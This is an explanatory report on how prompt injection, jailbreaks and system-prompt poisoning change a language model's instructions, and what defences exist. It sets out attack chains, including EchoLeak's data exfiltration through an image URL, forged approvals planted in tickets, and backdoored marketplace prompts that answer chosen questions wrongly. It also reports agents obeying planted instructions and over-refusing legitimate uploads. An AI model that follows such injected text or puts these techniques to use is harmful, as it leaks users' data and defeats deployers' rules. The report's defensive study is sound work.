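# How attackers change the instructions a language model receives, and what protects prompt-based rules

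## How rules written in prompts govern a language model

Prompt-based governance means controlling a language model's behaviour by writing rules in natural language into its input. For example, a company that runs a customer-service chatbot can write a few paragraphs of English setting out which questions the chatbot answers, which tools it may use and what it must never promise. The system prompt consists of standing instructions like these, which a developer or deployer places before the user's messages. Many commercial systems depend on system prompts, and policymakers in the United States and the European Union have begun to refer to them.

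The model receives its rules as text, just as it receives customers' messages, web pages, e-mails and notes from earlier sessions. People with no authority over the system write much of this other material. An attacker who controls some of it, or who gains access to the rules, can change the instructions the model acts on. How much the attacker can do depends on how software combines these texts into the model's input.

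### Tokens, roles and templates

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. A model can continue any text this way. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, says the chatbot format came from later training, when OpenAI fine-tuned its models on inputs formatted as conversations. In those conversations, the model writes only the assistant's part.

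A chat template produces the layout by joining a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user, assistant or tool, into one sequence, with special control tokens to mark where each message begins and ends. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual of a widely used software library, describes the result as "still just a sequence of tokens".

Each family of models has its own control tokens for the same roles. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) lists these tokens by model and reports an experiment that changed only the role marker around an identical passage. This change affected how readily models flagged errors in the passage. The markers' influence comes from training, and they sit in the same sequence as the text they mark.

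Role names also vary. In OpenAI's *harmony response format*, the template for its gpt-oss models, the system message contains settings such as reasoning effort, and the developer message contains what most people call the system prompt. The models do not work correctly without this template.

The application, not the model, sets each message's role. Developers using OpenAI's API can even submit "assistant" messages that no model produced. A role marker is therefore only as reliable as the software that applied it. If that software assigns the wrong role to a stranger's e-mail, the model has no separate record it can use to correct the mistake.

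### How software assembles the context

An online shop might use a support agent to handle complaints. An agent is a language model that calls tools and acts on the results. This agent's tools are an order database, a ticket system and a payment service. Its system prompt contains one firm rule, which is never to refund more than $100 without approval. The detailed policy, including deadlines, exceptions and a list of people who may approve refunds, is in a searchable store of several hundred documents.

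*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a case much like this one among its six tasks from the support desk of an e-commerce company. The agent may offer a small goodwill credit, but the customer demands far more. A larger refund needs approval from Finance, and no such approval exists. The benchmark marks a reply as wrong if it promises the refund or claims that the request has gone to Finance.

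Software builds a language model's input, called the context, anew for every response. This process is called context assembly. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes how it works in a coding agent. Before each call to the model, the software chooses which instructions to include, how much of the conversation to keep, what to carry over from earlier interactions and which outside information to add. It then makes the result fit within a token budget.

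Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, write the context as a function of its components, among them instructions, outside knowledge, memory and the user's request. For questions of security it helps to divide the components according to who can write to them:

c = T(s, m, R_k(q), d, u)

Here c is the context, T is the template and the software that fills it, and s is the system prompt. The agent's memory, m, is text it saved in earlier sessions. For a query q, R_k(q) is the k texts that a search of the store returns. The results of tool calls are d, and u is the user's message and the earlier turns of the conversation.

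| Part | Who can normally write to it | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| T | The model provider designs the format; the developer's software fills it | The chat format and the code that joins the parts |
| s | The developer or deployer | The $100 rule |
| m | The agent, from material in earlier sessions; sometimes the user | A note that a customer prefers store credit |
| R_k(q) | Anyone who can add to or edit the store | Passages of the refund policy |
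| d | Anyone who can write to the sources that the tools fetch | Order records, ticket comments, e-mails |
| u | The user | The complaint |

Untrusted text is text that someone without authority over the system could have written. In the shop, u and d contain a lot of it, since the customer types the complaint and may also have written comments on the ticket that the agent fetches. It is less clear whether m and R_k(q) contain untrusted text. An agent that takes notes on a ticket can copy a stranger's words into its memory, and a store that holds suppliers' manuals or old tickets alongside the refund policy includes text written by people outside the policy team.

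From the finished context the model generates its output y, with probability p(y | c). Mei and colleagues give this as a product with one factor for each token:

p(y | c) = p(y₁ | c) × p(y₂ | y₁, c) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, c) × …

The probability of each output token depends on the whole context c. A rule in the prompt can affect the output only as part of that context. It makes some continuations less probable, but everything else in the context also affects their probabilities.

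An agent's output may be a tool call instead of a reply. In the loop that OpenAI describes, the application then runs the tool, appends the result as a new message and invokes the model again, repeating this until the model ends its turn. So d grows during a task, and the context in which the model issues the refund can differ a good deal from the one in which it greeted the customer. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) makes the same point about agents in general, whose software repeatedly assembles, modifies and compresses the context as they work.

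### Retrieving a long rulebook

The shop could paste its entire policy into s, but a model accepts only a limited number of tokens. Mei and colleagues point out that the computation in self-attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others, grows with the square of the input's length, and that commercial providers charge by the token. Long rulebooks therefore tend to stay in a store, and software fetches the passages that seem relevant to the case, a process called retrieval.

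The usual method relies on embeddings. An embedding model turns a text t into a list of numbers, the vector φ(t), in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Software compares the query with each stored text by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

sim(q, t) = φ(q) · φ(t) / (‖φ(q)‖ ‖φ(t)‖)

It then ranks the texts and returns the k with the highest scores, the top-k. The score measures only resemblance. It does not reflect who wrote a text, whether the text is still in force, or how much damage follows if the agent never receives it. Because k is fixed, each text that enters the top-k displaces another.

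*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that governs agents by adding written security policies to the system prompt. The system scores each policy in its library by cosine similarity to the user's request and selects three, with at most two from the same family of related rules. It appends these to the prompt, along with the general rule above each one.

Putting a complete rulebook in a model's prompt does not always work better than letting the model search for the relevant rules. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated bank whose support agent works from 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens in all. Each search returns ten documents and the average task requires nearly nineteen, so the agent has to search several times with well-chosen queries. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at high reasoning effort, completed 24.7% of tasks when it searched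 with the better of two embedding models, but only about 12% when all the documents were in its system prompt. Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed roughly 12 to 13% either way. Stronger models have since replaced both, and success rates would probably be higher today.

Search also missed many of the necessary documents, even though nobody was attacking the system. With the same embedding model, 57% of the necessary documents appeared at some point in the context of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 28% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. The agent writes the search query, so a weaker agent finds fewer of its own rules. Even when the researchers supplied exactly the right documents, the best model completed only 39.7% of the tasks.

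The software that assembles the context also decides where to put a retrieved rule. Le and colleagues attach it to the system prompt, whereas the bank's agent receives it as a tool result. Under OpenAI's 2025 specification, tool results have no authority unless an instruction with higher authority grants it. A shop whose agent retrieves its policy by search would therefore have to tell the agent, in the system prompt, to follow what the data store returns. That instruction would give authority to every text in the data store, including any that an intruder has added.

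### The prompt stack

The shop's rule reaches the model along with instructions from other parties. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes these layers of instructions as a prompt stack. The model provider's baseline rules come first, and nobody further down can override them. Instructions from the developer and the deployer, who adapt the model to a particular use, come next, and the user's preferences come last. Providers train their models to respect this kind of order, known as an instruction hierarchy.

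OpenAI's 2025 specification ranks instructions on a finer scale, and when two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one prevails. OpenAI issued a new edition in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it keeps the same broad arrangement, in which OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

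The parties who write a model's instructions often cannot see one another's text. Neumann and colleagues report that most providers keep their system prompts confidential, and a developer who builds on OpenAI's models may not know that OpenAI has inserted a system message. An output can reflect the wishes of three or four parties, none of whom has read the whole context.

Deployers accept this because prompts are convenient. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on system-level instructions and found repeated praise for their low cost and easy deployment. Changing a prompt requires no retraining and takes effect at once. If the shop wants to lower its limit to $50, an employee edits one figure, and the company's lawyers can read the result. The review also reports that people can read a rule without being able to predict how a model will behave under it, and that prompt writers work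 largely by trial and error. Even the choice between "must" and "should" can affect the response. An intruder with an employee's password can also change a rule as quickly as the employee can.

### Controls outside the prompt

A deployer can also control a model without relying on the prompt. Training changes the model's weights, and therefore p, so a tendency such as refusing to help with weapons is present whatever s contains. Training is slow and expensive, so it is hardly practical for setting one shop's refund limit. Output filters inspect y after the model produces it. Guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, can do this without changing the model they protect.

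External enforcement means that ordinary software checks what an agent may do, whatever the model outputs. In the shop, the payment service would reject any refund above $100 that lacked an approval on file. A persuasive message could still lead the agent to promise such a refund, but the payment service would not issue it.

Written rules often take the place of such checks. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces a page of instructions on cancellations and compensation for an airline agent in τ-bench, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues extended. One rule allows certain classes of customer a $100 certificate per passenger after a cancelled flight. The instructions on cancellations include the statement "The API does not check these for the agent", so if the agent misapplies the rules, the booking software carries out the cancellation anyway.

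### Four ways to defeat the refund rule

Suppose a customer of the shop wants a $900 refund and has no approval. The most direct method is to change the limit in the rule from $100 to $1,000. This requires write access to the prompt file or the stored policy, which the shop means to control. The model then correctly applies the altered rule in that conversation and every later one until somebody notices.

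An attacker without that access may be able to add a competing rule. The attacker leaves the genuine text unchanged but adds a document to the store, or a note to the agent's memory, that sets a higher limit for some group of customers. The context then contains two rules on the same matter, and the outcome depends on which one the model applies.

A rule can also be missing from what the model receives. The shop's $100 limit is in s and reaches the model each time, but the list of people who may approve an exception is in the store. If other texts score higher for the query, R_k(q) omits the list, even though it is still in the store, unaltered. The model then receives the limit but cannot tell a valid approval from an invalid one. Rules can also be lost when a system shortens the context to make it fit. ChatGPT shortens conversations that exceed the model's capacity, giving priority to the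 newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what was removed. The bank's agent in *τ-Knowledge* replaced its oldest search results with a placeholder when the context overflowed, though this happened with only one model, in 1 to 3% of runs.

Lastly, the rule can be present word for word, but the model gives priority to some other text, which might pass for a message from the shop's management. This text need not contradict the rule. In another of the e-commerce tasks in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, the ticket contains a planted comment in which the customer claims that a staff member has already agreed to a full refund and a discount. If the rule permits large refunds with approval, the comment works as a forged approval. Models have made this kind of mistake without any attacker. Shi and colleagues attribute about 4% of their agents' failures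 to excessive trust in what users said. In one task, the bank's records showed a dispute still under review, but the user asserted that all disputes had been approved, and many agents paid out the credits.

An attack may combine several of these. For example, one planted document can push the genuine policy out of the search results and replace it with a laxer one. The four are still worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Access controls on the prompt file prevent alteration but do not stop an attack made through a ticket comment. Even a model that ranks its instructions perfectly cannot apply a rule that never reached its context.

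## Prompt injection and the missing line between instructions and data

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows untrusted text as an instruction. The attacker needs no access to the system prompt or the stored policies. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types the text into the conversation. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result, and its author may never use the system. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. An applicant hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview, and the model follows the instruction.

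### Injection and jailbreaking

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its provider's rules. People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, but the attacks differ in who carries them out, who is harmed and whose authority the attacker takes over.

| Attack | Attacker | Who usually suffers | Authority at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | Third parties and the model provider | The provider's, which the user defies |
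| Direct injection | The user | The developer or deployer | The developer's, which the user assumes |
| Indirect injection | Someone outside the conversation | The user, often the deployer too | The user's or the developer's, which an outsider assumes |

In the online shop, a customer who coaxes the support agent into explaining how to make a weapon has jailbroken it. A customer who gets the agent to accept a fake management notice lifting the $100 refund limit has injected an instruction directly, and the shop loses money. If a supplier's manual in the document store contains an instruction to forward customers' addresses, the injection is indirect and the customers are the victims.

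Papers differ on how to distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections. *The Prompt Report* (2024) bases the distinction on whether there are developer instructions to override. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) says that a jailbreak makes a malicious request look harmless, while an injection makes user input look like a system-level instruction. Some attacks do both. The distinction still matters for defence, because a model trained to refuse harmful requests has no obvious reason to refuse an injected request to forward an e-mail, which is harmless when the user wants it.

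### From GPT-3 to Copilot

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In November of that year, Perez and Ribeiro showed in *Ignore Previous Prompt* that simple handwritten inputs could misdirect GPT-3, then OpenAI's most widely deployed model. They considered 35 applications, according to *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), and pursued two goals. In goal hijacking, the model prints a phrase the attacker chose instead of performing its task. In prompt leaking, it reveals its system prompt. The attacker in these tests was the user. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection in 2023, using hidden text on a web page to make a chatbot override its system rules.

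Two years later, the same weakness appeared in a product that thousands of companies used. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their e-mail and files. The security firm Aim Security discovered the vulnerability (CVE-2025-32711) in January 2025. The attacker had no account at the target company and could not question Copilot directly, but could send an employee an e-mail.

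That e-mail contained instructions worded like an ordinary business request to the recipient, and Microsoft's classifier for injection attempts let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, retrieval placed the e-mail in the context next to internal documents. Copilot followed the instructions and wrote confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The program displaying the answer fetched the image automatically, which delivered the details to the attacker. Microsoft's filter for removing external links missed this one because of its format, and its policy of blocking requests to unapproved sites didn't stop the request because it went through an allowed Microsoft service.

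*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure, and knew of no attack on a customer. EchoLeak therefore shows that researchers could steal data from a deployed product, but not that attackers did.

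Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world "zero-click" exploit of its kind. The employee opens no link or attachment, though someone does have to use Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar flaw in the same product that required a click. Researchers found that flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, did not need the user's browser. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, where an employer's monitoring might not detect it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

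The EchoLeak attack did not change the system prompt Microsoft had written for Copilot. The link filter and the site policy were meant to stop data from leaving, and did not address why Copilot followed instructions in an outsider's e-mail.

### Why obedience to the right source is only a tendency

The usual explanation has three premises:

1. Instructions and data reach the model in one sequence of tokens.
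2. Role markers affect the model only because training taught it to respond to them.
3. Training covers a finite number of cases, while an attacker can word a text in endlessly many ways.

If all three hold, training has made the model more or less likely to obey the right source, but nothing in the design guarantees that it will.

The chat template produces a single sequence of tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token in a table, and a word gets the same vector whether it comes from the system prompt or a stranger's e-mail. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) compared public collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages. Depending on the tokenizer, 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also occurred in the messages. The model therefore has to infer where a text came from,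 which remains possible because later layers combine each token with its surroundings, including the role markers.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured what that inference relies on. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five roles: system, user, assistant, tool output and the model's own reasoning. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates a token's role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn to distinguish the roles only from the markers' effect on those activations.

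In a conversation about gardening with the correct markers in place, the probe assigned the reasoning passages of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b an 85% probability of being reasoning. That probability was 83% after the researchers removed every marker. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user markers, it was 85% again, and the probability of "user" was only 2%. The style of the text produced the same internal signal as the marker, and style outweighed the marker when the two conflicted.

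Indirect injection typically involves a request that sounds like a user's but arrives in a tool result. Ye and colleagues reproduced this situation with 200 real conversations and four models. When they put text written by users inside tool markers, it was still rated 76 to 88% likely to be user text. They also ran 1,000 trials in which an agent summarised a web page containing a planted request to send out a private file. The agent complied in 2% of trials when the request registered least strongly as user text, and in 70% when it registered most strongly.

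These were open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and a linear probe picks up only part of what a model computes. *The Self-Correction Illusion* also changed only the markers and found that they have some effect. The premise about markers still holds, but the problem is worse than usually described, because training has taught these models to respond to style as well as markers, and the attacker chooses the style.

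The premise about finite training is weaker than it looks. People learn to add from a few hundred sums and can then add numbers they have never seen. A model might likewise learn, from finitely many examples, to treat any tool result as information, whatever its wording. Ye and colleagues call this role perception and contrast it with attack memorisation, in which a model refuses requests that resemble attacks from its training. Their probe results suggest that current defences rely mostly on memorisation. Memorisation fails on unfamiliar attacks. It can also block legitimate requests, since a model that treats every file upload as a likely attack will sometimes refuse one its user asked for.

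So a model's success against past attacks does not prove that it will resist the next one, though it need not fail either. Providers can train models to rank instructions by source, which makes them more likely to resist attacks but does not guarantee that they will. For this reason, Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), still described prompt injection as an unsolved architectural problem in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

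### The comparison with SQL injection

Programmers have solved a problem that looks much the same in SQL, the language software uses to send commands to a database. If the shop's website pastes whatever a customer types into the middle of an SQL command, the customer can type SQL that changes what the command does, perhaps exposing every order on file. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command with a placeholder where the customer's text will go. The database treats whatever fills the placeholder as a value and never as a command, however it is worded.

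David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, considers comparing prompt injection to SQL injection dangerous because it leads security staff to expect a similar fix. A database engine handles commands and values differently. A language model only predicts the next token, so a developer cannot confine the data to a separate operation. The article concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

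It proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. Copilot was one, since it could read files that the sender of the e-mail could not. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that nobody can do the same for a language model, and that designers should therefore restrict what it can do and reject uses where the remaining risk is too great.

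Pant and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from older software. They compare prompt injection to buffer overflows, in which a program's memory holds code and data together and an attacker gets data to run as code. Defenders took about three decades to contain that problem, with help from processors that mark some areas of memory as non-executable. A similar mark might be possible in language models.

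### Marking data inside the model

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, built one. ASIDE gives every token two possible vectors, one for use in instructions and one for use in data. If E(x) is the usual vector for token x, then

- in an instruction, x enters the model as E(x);
- in data, x enters as R·E(x), where R is a fixed rotation.

The rotation takes the vector's coordinates in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). A token's data vector is always perpendicular to its instruction vector, because the dot product of each pair with its rotated version is −ab + ab = 0. Lengths and angles among the data vectors stay the same, so similar words remain similar. The method adds no parameters. The surrounding software decides which tokens to rotate, and nothing an attacker writes can undo the rotation, whereas an attacker may be able to imitate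 a control token in the text.

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, none of them attacks. For comparison they trained standard models that received special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining them. A separation score measures whether a model carries out a stray instruction when it appears among the instructions and leaves it alone when it appears in the data. ASIDE raised this score by between 12 and 44 percentage points. Average attack success rates for indirect injection also fell:

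| Test | Standard model | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attacks similar to the training data | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, attacks unlike the training data | 45% | 36% |

The rotation itself seems to be responsible. When the researchers gave the injected words instruction vectors instead of data vectors, the model followed them nearly twice as often.

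ASIDE thus undermines the first premise, since the source of each token is now part of its vector. The second premise still holds. The model learns from examples what to do about a rotated vector, just as it does for a role marker, and after ASIDE's training it still followed more than a quarter of the StruQ injections. *ASIDE* also covers only single exchanges in which the software knows in advance which text is data, whereas agents work over many turns. *Heads of Security* (2026) intervenes deeper in the model, with learned gates on its attention mechanism. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists other possibilities, such as typed regions of the context, and says the common difficulty is making such labels effective "rather than merely decorative".

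### Data that the user wants obeyed

Even with a perfect label, an agent would still have to decide which instructions in data to follow, because people often want it to act on them. Suppose an employee of the shop tells the agent to deal with a supplier's e-mail, which asks for a copy of last month's invoice. The request comes from an outsider and reaches the agent in a tool result, but the employee wants the agent to carry it out.

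Software usually comes with a README, a file with installation instructions. A programmer who asks a coding agent to set up a program wants the agent to run the commands in that file, even though a stranger wrote them. If one of the commands uploads the programmer's passwords, the agent should skip it and run the rest. All the commands have the same author and the same role marker, so the agent cannot use either to decide which one to skip.

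Quotation creates the opposite problem. An employee might paste a suspicious payment demand into the chat and ask whether it is genuine. The demand is then part of a user message, which normally has authority, but the employee wants an opinion on it and does not want the agent to pay.

It is therefore better for an agent to give outside text as much authority as the user grants it for the task than to ignore all instructions in data. Ignoring them all would make the agent useless for the supplier's e-mail and the README, and would not help with the pasted demand unless the agent could first recognise it as data. OpenAI's 2025 rule on tool results bases authority on what the user grants, but users rarely state the limits. Nobody who asks for help with an installation adds that the passwords should stay on the computer, so the agent has to work that out from what the user is trying to achieve.

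Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, measured what happens when defences apply too broad a rule. They inserted a question into a text and gave the model a task for which the question counted as content. In one example, the model must list the universities in a document that contains an inserted question asking which state Stanford University is in. A model that answers "California" has obeyed the insertion. One that includes Stanford in its list has correctly treated the question as data, while one that omits Stanford has ignored part of the document. An ordinary security test would count the last two as equally successful.

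Across 1,168 examples, none of the 48 configurations of models and defences did well at both keeping planted content and not obeying it. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B kept the content 96.5% of the time but obeyed it in 52% of cases. With SecAlign, a training-based defence, it obeyed the content in less than 1% of cases but dropped it in 29%. ASIDE showed the same pattern on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, reducing obedience from 49% to 6% but increasing omissions from 8% to 25%. ISE, a rival method that adds a learned offset to data vectors instead of rotating them, reduced obedience to 14%, whereas it made little difference in Zverev and colleagues' tests.

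Further training can reduce the trade-off, evidently by teaching a model to keep planted text without following it. Hermon and colleagues trained the SecAlign version of the 8B model further, rewarding it for preserving planted text as content. On editing tasks, which this training had not included, omissions fell from 53.5% to 16.8% while obedience stayed below 1%. However, the benchmark has no cases like the README, where the right response is to follow some of the text.

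Where a system must choose between keeping a suspicious passage and deleting it, Hermon and colleagues calculate the choice from its costs. Let p be the probability that the passage is an attack, C_s the cost of falling for it and C_f the cost of losing a genuine passage. Deleting is better when p × C_s exceeds (1 − p) × C_f, that is, when

p > C_f / (C_f + C_s)

If a wrongful refund would cost the shop $900 and losing a legitimate sentence would cost $1 in staff time, the agent should delete any passage with more than about a 0.1% chance of being an attack. A missing sentence might do more harm to a firm translating contracts, in which case the agent should keep the same passage. A model can't tell from the passage how much harm each mistake would do, so the deployer has to provide that information.

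### What the impossibility theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to prove that no defence of this general kind can be complete. The most informative result predates most of the defences. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model's output distribution P as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

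P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The weight α can be tiny. Now put into the context a text s that P₋ would be likelier to produce than P₊. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the bad component become

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

If each additional sentence raises the logarithm of the second ratio by at least β on average, the odds grow exponentially with the length of s. Enough sentences will overcome any α above zero. Wolf and colleagues prove that a suitable prompt exists with a length of

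(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences, where ε is how far the behaviour may still fall short of the bad component's. Suppose that log(1/α) is 18, so that the bad component starts with a weight of about one in 66 million. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives between four and five sentences. Both parameter values lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models.

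A second theorem shows that, under some further assumptions, a protective system prompt means the attacker needs a longer prompt, but it never makes the attack impossible. The extra length needed is roughly proportional to the length of the system prompt. In an experiment on Llama 2 13B, a default protective prompt delayed the change in behaviour by about one sentence.

The theorem depends on the mixture. It assumes that P₋ behaves badly whatever text comes before it, and it would no longer apply if training could bring α down to exactly zero. The proof builds its prompt by sampling text from P₋, which an attacker normally can't do. Wolf and colleagues approximated P₋ by fine-tuning a copy of the model to misbehave, and text from this copy did make the original misbehave. An attacker facing a closed model has no such copy, and the theorem gives no upper bound on how long finding a prompt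 would then take.

Pant and colleagues start from premises close to the three above and conclude that a model which processes instructions and data together cannot guarantee correct behaviour for every way of encoding an input. The last step of their proof moves from "training does not guarantee the same response" to "the response differs", which does not follow, so the proof shows only that correct behaviour is not guaranteed. In their small test, two models refused harmful requests under all five injection techniques. They exempt architectures with a mark that attackers cannot forge and cite ASIDE as an early example, but ASIDE's attack rates show that a model outside the theorem can still fail often.

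*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) shows that a wrapper, a program that rewrites a prompt before the model receives it, cannot make every output safe if it is continuous (similar prompts get similar rewrites) and leaves every safe prompt unchanged. A prompt on the boundary of the safe region does not count as safe, but there are safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. Because the wrapper leaves those prompts unchanged, continuity forces it to leave the boundary prompt unchanged too. A defence can avoid this limit by giving up continuity, for example by rejecting some prompts outright, but it may then treat nearly identical requests differently.

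The broadest claim comes from *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), by Vassilev, a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Vassilev adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that any finite set of guardrails will miss some adversarial prompts. But the unprovable statement in the proof is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a given prompt, not about whether the prompt violates a policy. A guardrail could be unable to prove that statement and still block the prompt. For example, a guardrail that blocks every prompt would be useless, but it would let no attack through.

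At their strongest, these theorems establish that for a broad class of models and policies, some input will defeat the policy. They do not establish that such inputs are easy to find, and Vassilev notes that the proof gives attackers no method for constructing them. Researchers have to measure by experiment how hard they are to find, and the difficulty has changed. Perez and Ribeiro needed only simple handwritten inputs to misdirect GPT-3. When Hermon and colleagues planted instructions in the tool results of 252 agent tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 carried out none of them. But the researchers had fixed those instructions in advance, whereas an attacker who can see a model's responses can revise the text and try again.

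## Tampering with the system prompt

System prompt poisoning means changing a system prompt without authorisation. An attacker who can edit the online shop's prompt can raise its refund limit directly, without disguising an instruction as a management notice or rewording it until it gets past a filter.

An altered system prompt affects every conversation an agent has, while an injected instruction normally affects only the conversations whose context contains it. To steal data from two companies through EchoLeak, an attacker would have had to e-mail both. If the shop's agent handles 2,000 complaints a day and the staff take three days to notice that its system prompt has changed, it will have handled 6,000 complaints under the attacker's rule.

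### A definition that also covers harmless edits

Li, Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, define the attack formally. Let sᵗ be the original system prompt, sᵖ the altered one, and f(s, x) the model's output for system prompt s and user message x. An attack is system prompt poisoning if it produces an sᵖ such that, for some non-empty set X of user messages,

f(sᵖ, x) ≠ f(sᵗ, x) for every x in X

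They define prompt injection, by contrast, as a change to one user message while the system prompt stays the same:

f(sᵗ, xᵖ) ≠ f(sᵗ, xᵗ)

The two formulas capture the difference in reach, but the first doesn't require harm. If the shop's owner tells the agent to end its replies with "Kind regards", every output changes, but this isn't an attack. X can also consist of a single message, so almost any edit satisfies the formula. The formula doesn't include who made the edit or whether they had permission. A model can also give two different answers to the same message when the prompt hasn't changed, because software usually picks each token partly at random.

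The definition therefore does not distinguish attacks from routine maintenance. The evidence that poisoning is dangerous comes from Li and colleagues' measurements of how often models still answered correctly.

### How far accuracy falls

In experiments by Li and colleagues, the attacker can rewrite the system prompt but cannot control what users type and does not know which company's model is in use. They tried three kinds of alteration. One added an instruction that contradicted the prompt's purpose, another added worked examples with wrong answers, and the third added such examples with plausible but faulty reasoning.

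The tasks were 500 mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and the programming exercises in HumanEval. The four scenarios varied whether the standing instructions had the system role or were part of the ordinary conversation, and whether the model received each question separately or kept the history of a long session. The table gives accuracy before and after the contradictory instruction for the scenario with system-role instructions and separate questions.

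| Model | MATH, before | MATH, after | HumanEval, before | HumanEval, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.2% | 0.8% | 95.7% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.4% | 3.0% | 97.0% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 89.6% | 25.2% | 89.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.4% | 37.4% | 90.2% | 16.5% |

The models scored near zero because they obeyed an altered prompt that in effect ordered them to answer wrongly, not because they had lost the ability to do mathematics. The two rows for Gemini 2.5 Flash are the most informative because they compare the same model with reasoning on and off. It lost almost all its accuracy on MATH with reasoning on, but kept more than a quarter of it with reasoning off. The wrong examples lowered the reasoning models' accuracy nearly as much as the direct instruction did, leaving Gemini 2.5 Flash at 2.4% on MATH.

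When the instructions were in the ordinary conversation, a long session gave some protection, mostly to models that did not reason. In this setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on MATH fell from 77.4% to 52.0% with reasoning off and from 83.8% to 5.2% with reasoning on. The reasoning models mostly still scored below 15% after 500 turns of ordinary questions.

Li and colleagues also tried a common defence against prompt injection, which repeats the original task in every user message and tells the model to follow it. Accuracy stayed near zero on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model they tested it on. An instruction hierarchy should produce this result, because the corrupted rule has the developer's authority and the reminder has only the user's. A model that ranks developer instructions above user messages, as its provider intended, will disregard the reminder.

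Attacks this crude would not last long. If the shop's agent suddenly got nearly everything wrong, the staff would probably notice within the hour. To avoid detection, an attacker has to make a much narrower change.

### Prompts that misbehave on chosen questions

Many people download system prompts from public marketplaces instead of writing their own, so an attacker can get a corrupted prompt installed without breaking into the victim's system. *PARASITE* (Pham and Le, 2025) considers an attacker who uploads a prompt for, say, a history tutor. The prompt works normally except on questions the attacker has chosen, where it makes the model give a wrong answer. The attacker can send queries to the target model but cannot see its weights.

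Pham and Le scored answers by F1, which measures how closely an answer's words match those of a reference answer. They chose target questions that each model already answered correctly, then tested the poisoned prompts on new phrasings of those questions and on 1,000 unrelated ones. Replacing an ordinary handwritten prompt with a poisoned one lowered F1 on the target questions from 100 to 28 on DeepSeek-7B and from 99 to 52 on GPT-4o mini, though the GPT-4o mini test used only ten target questions.

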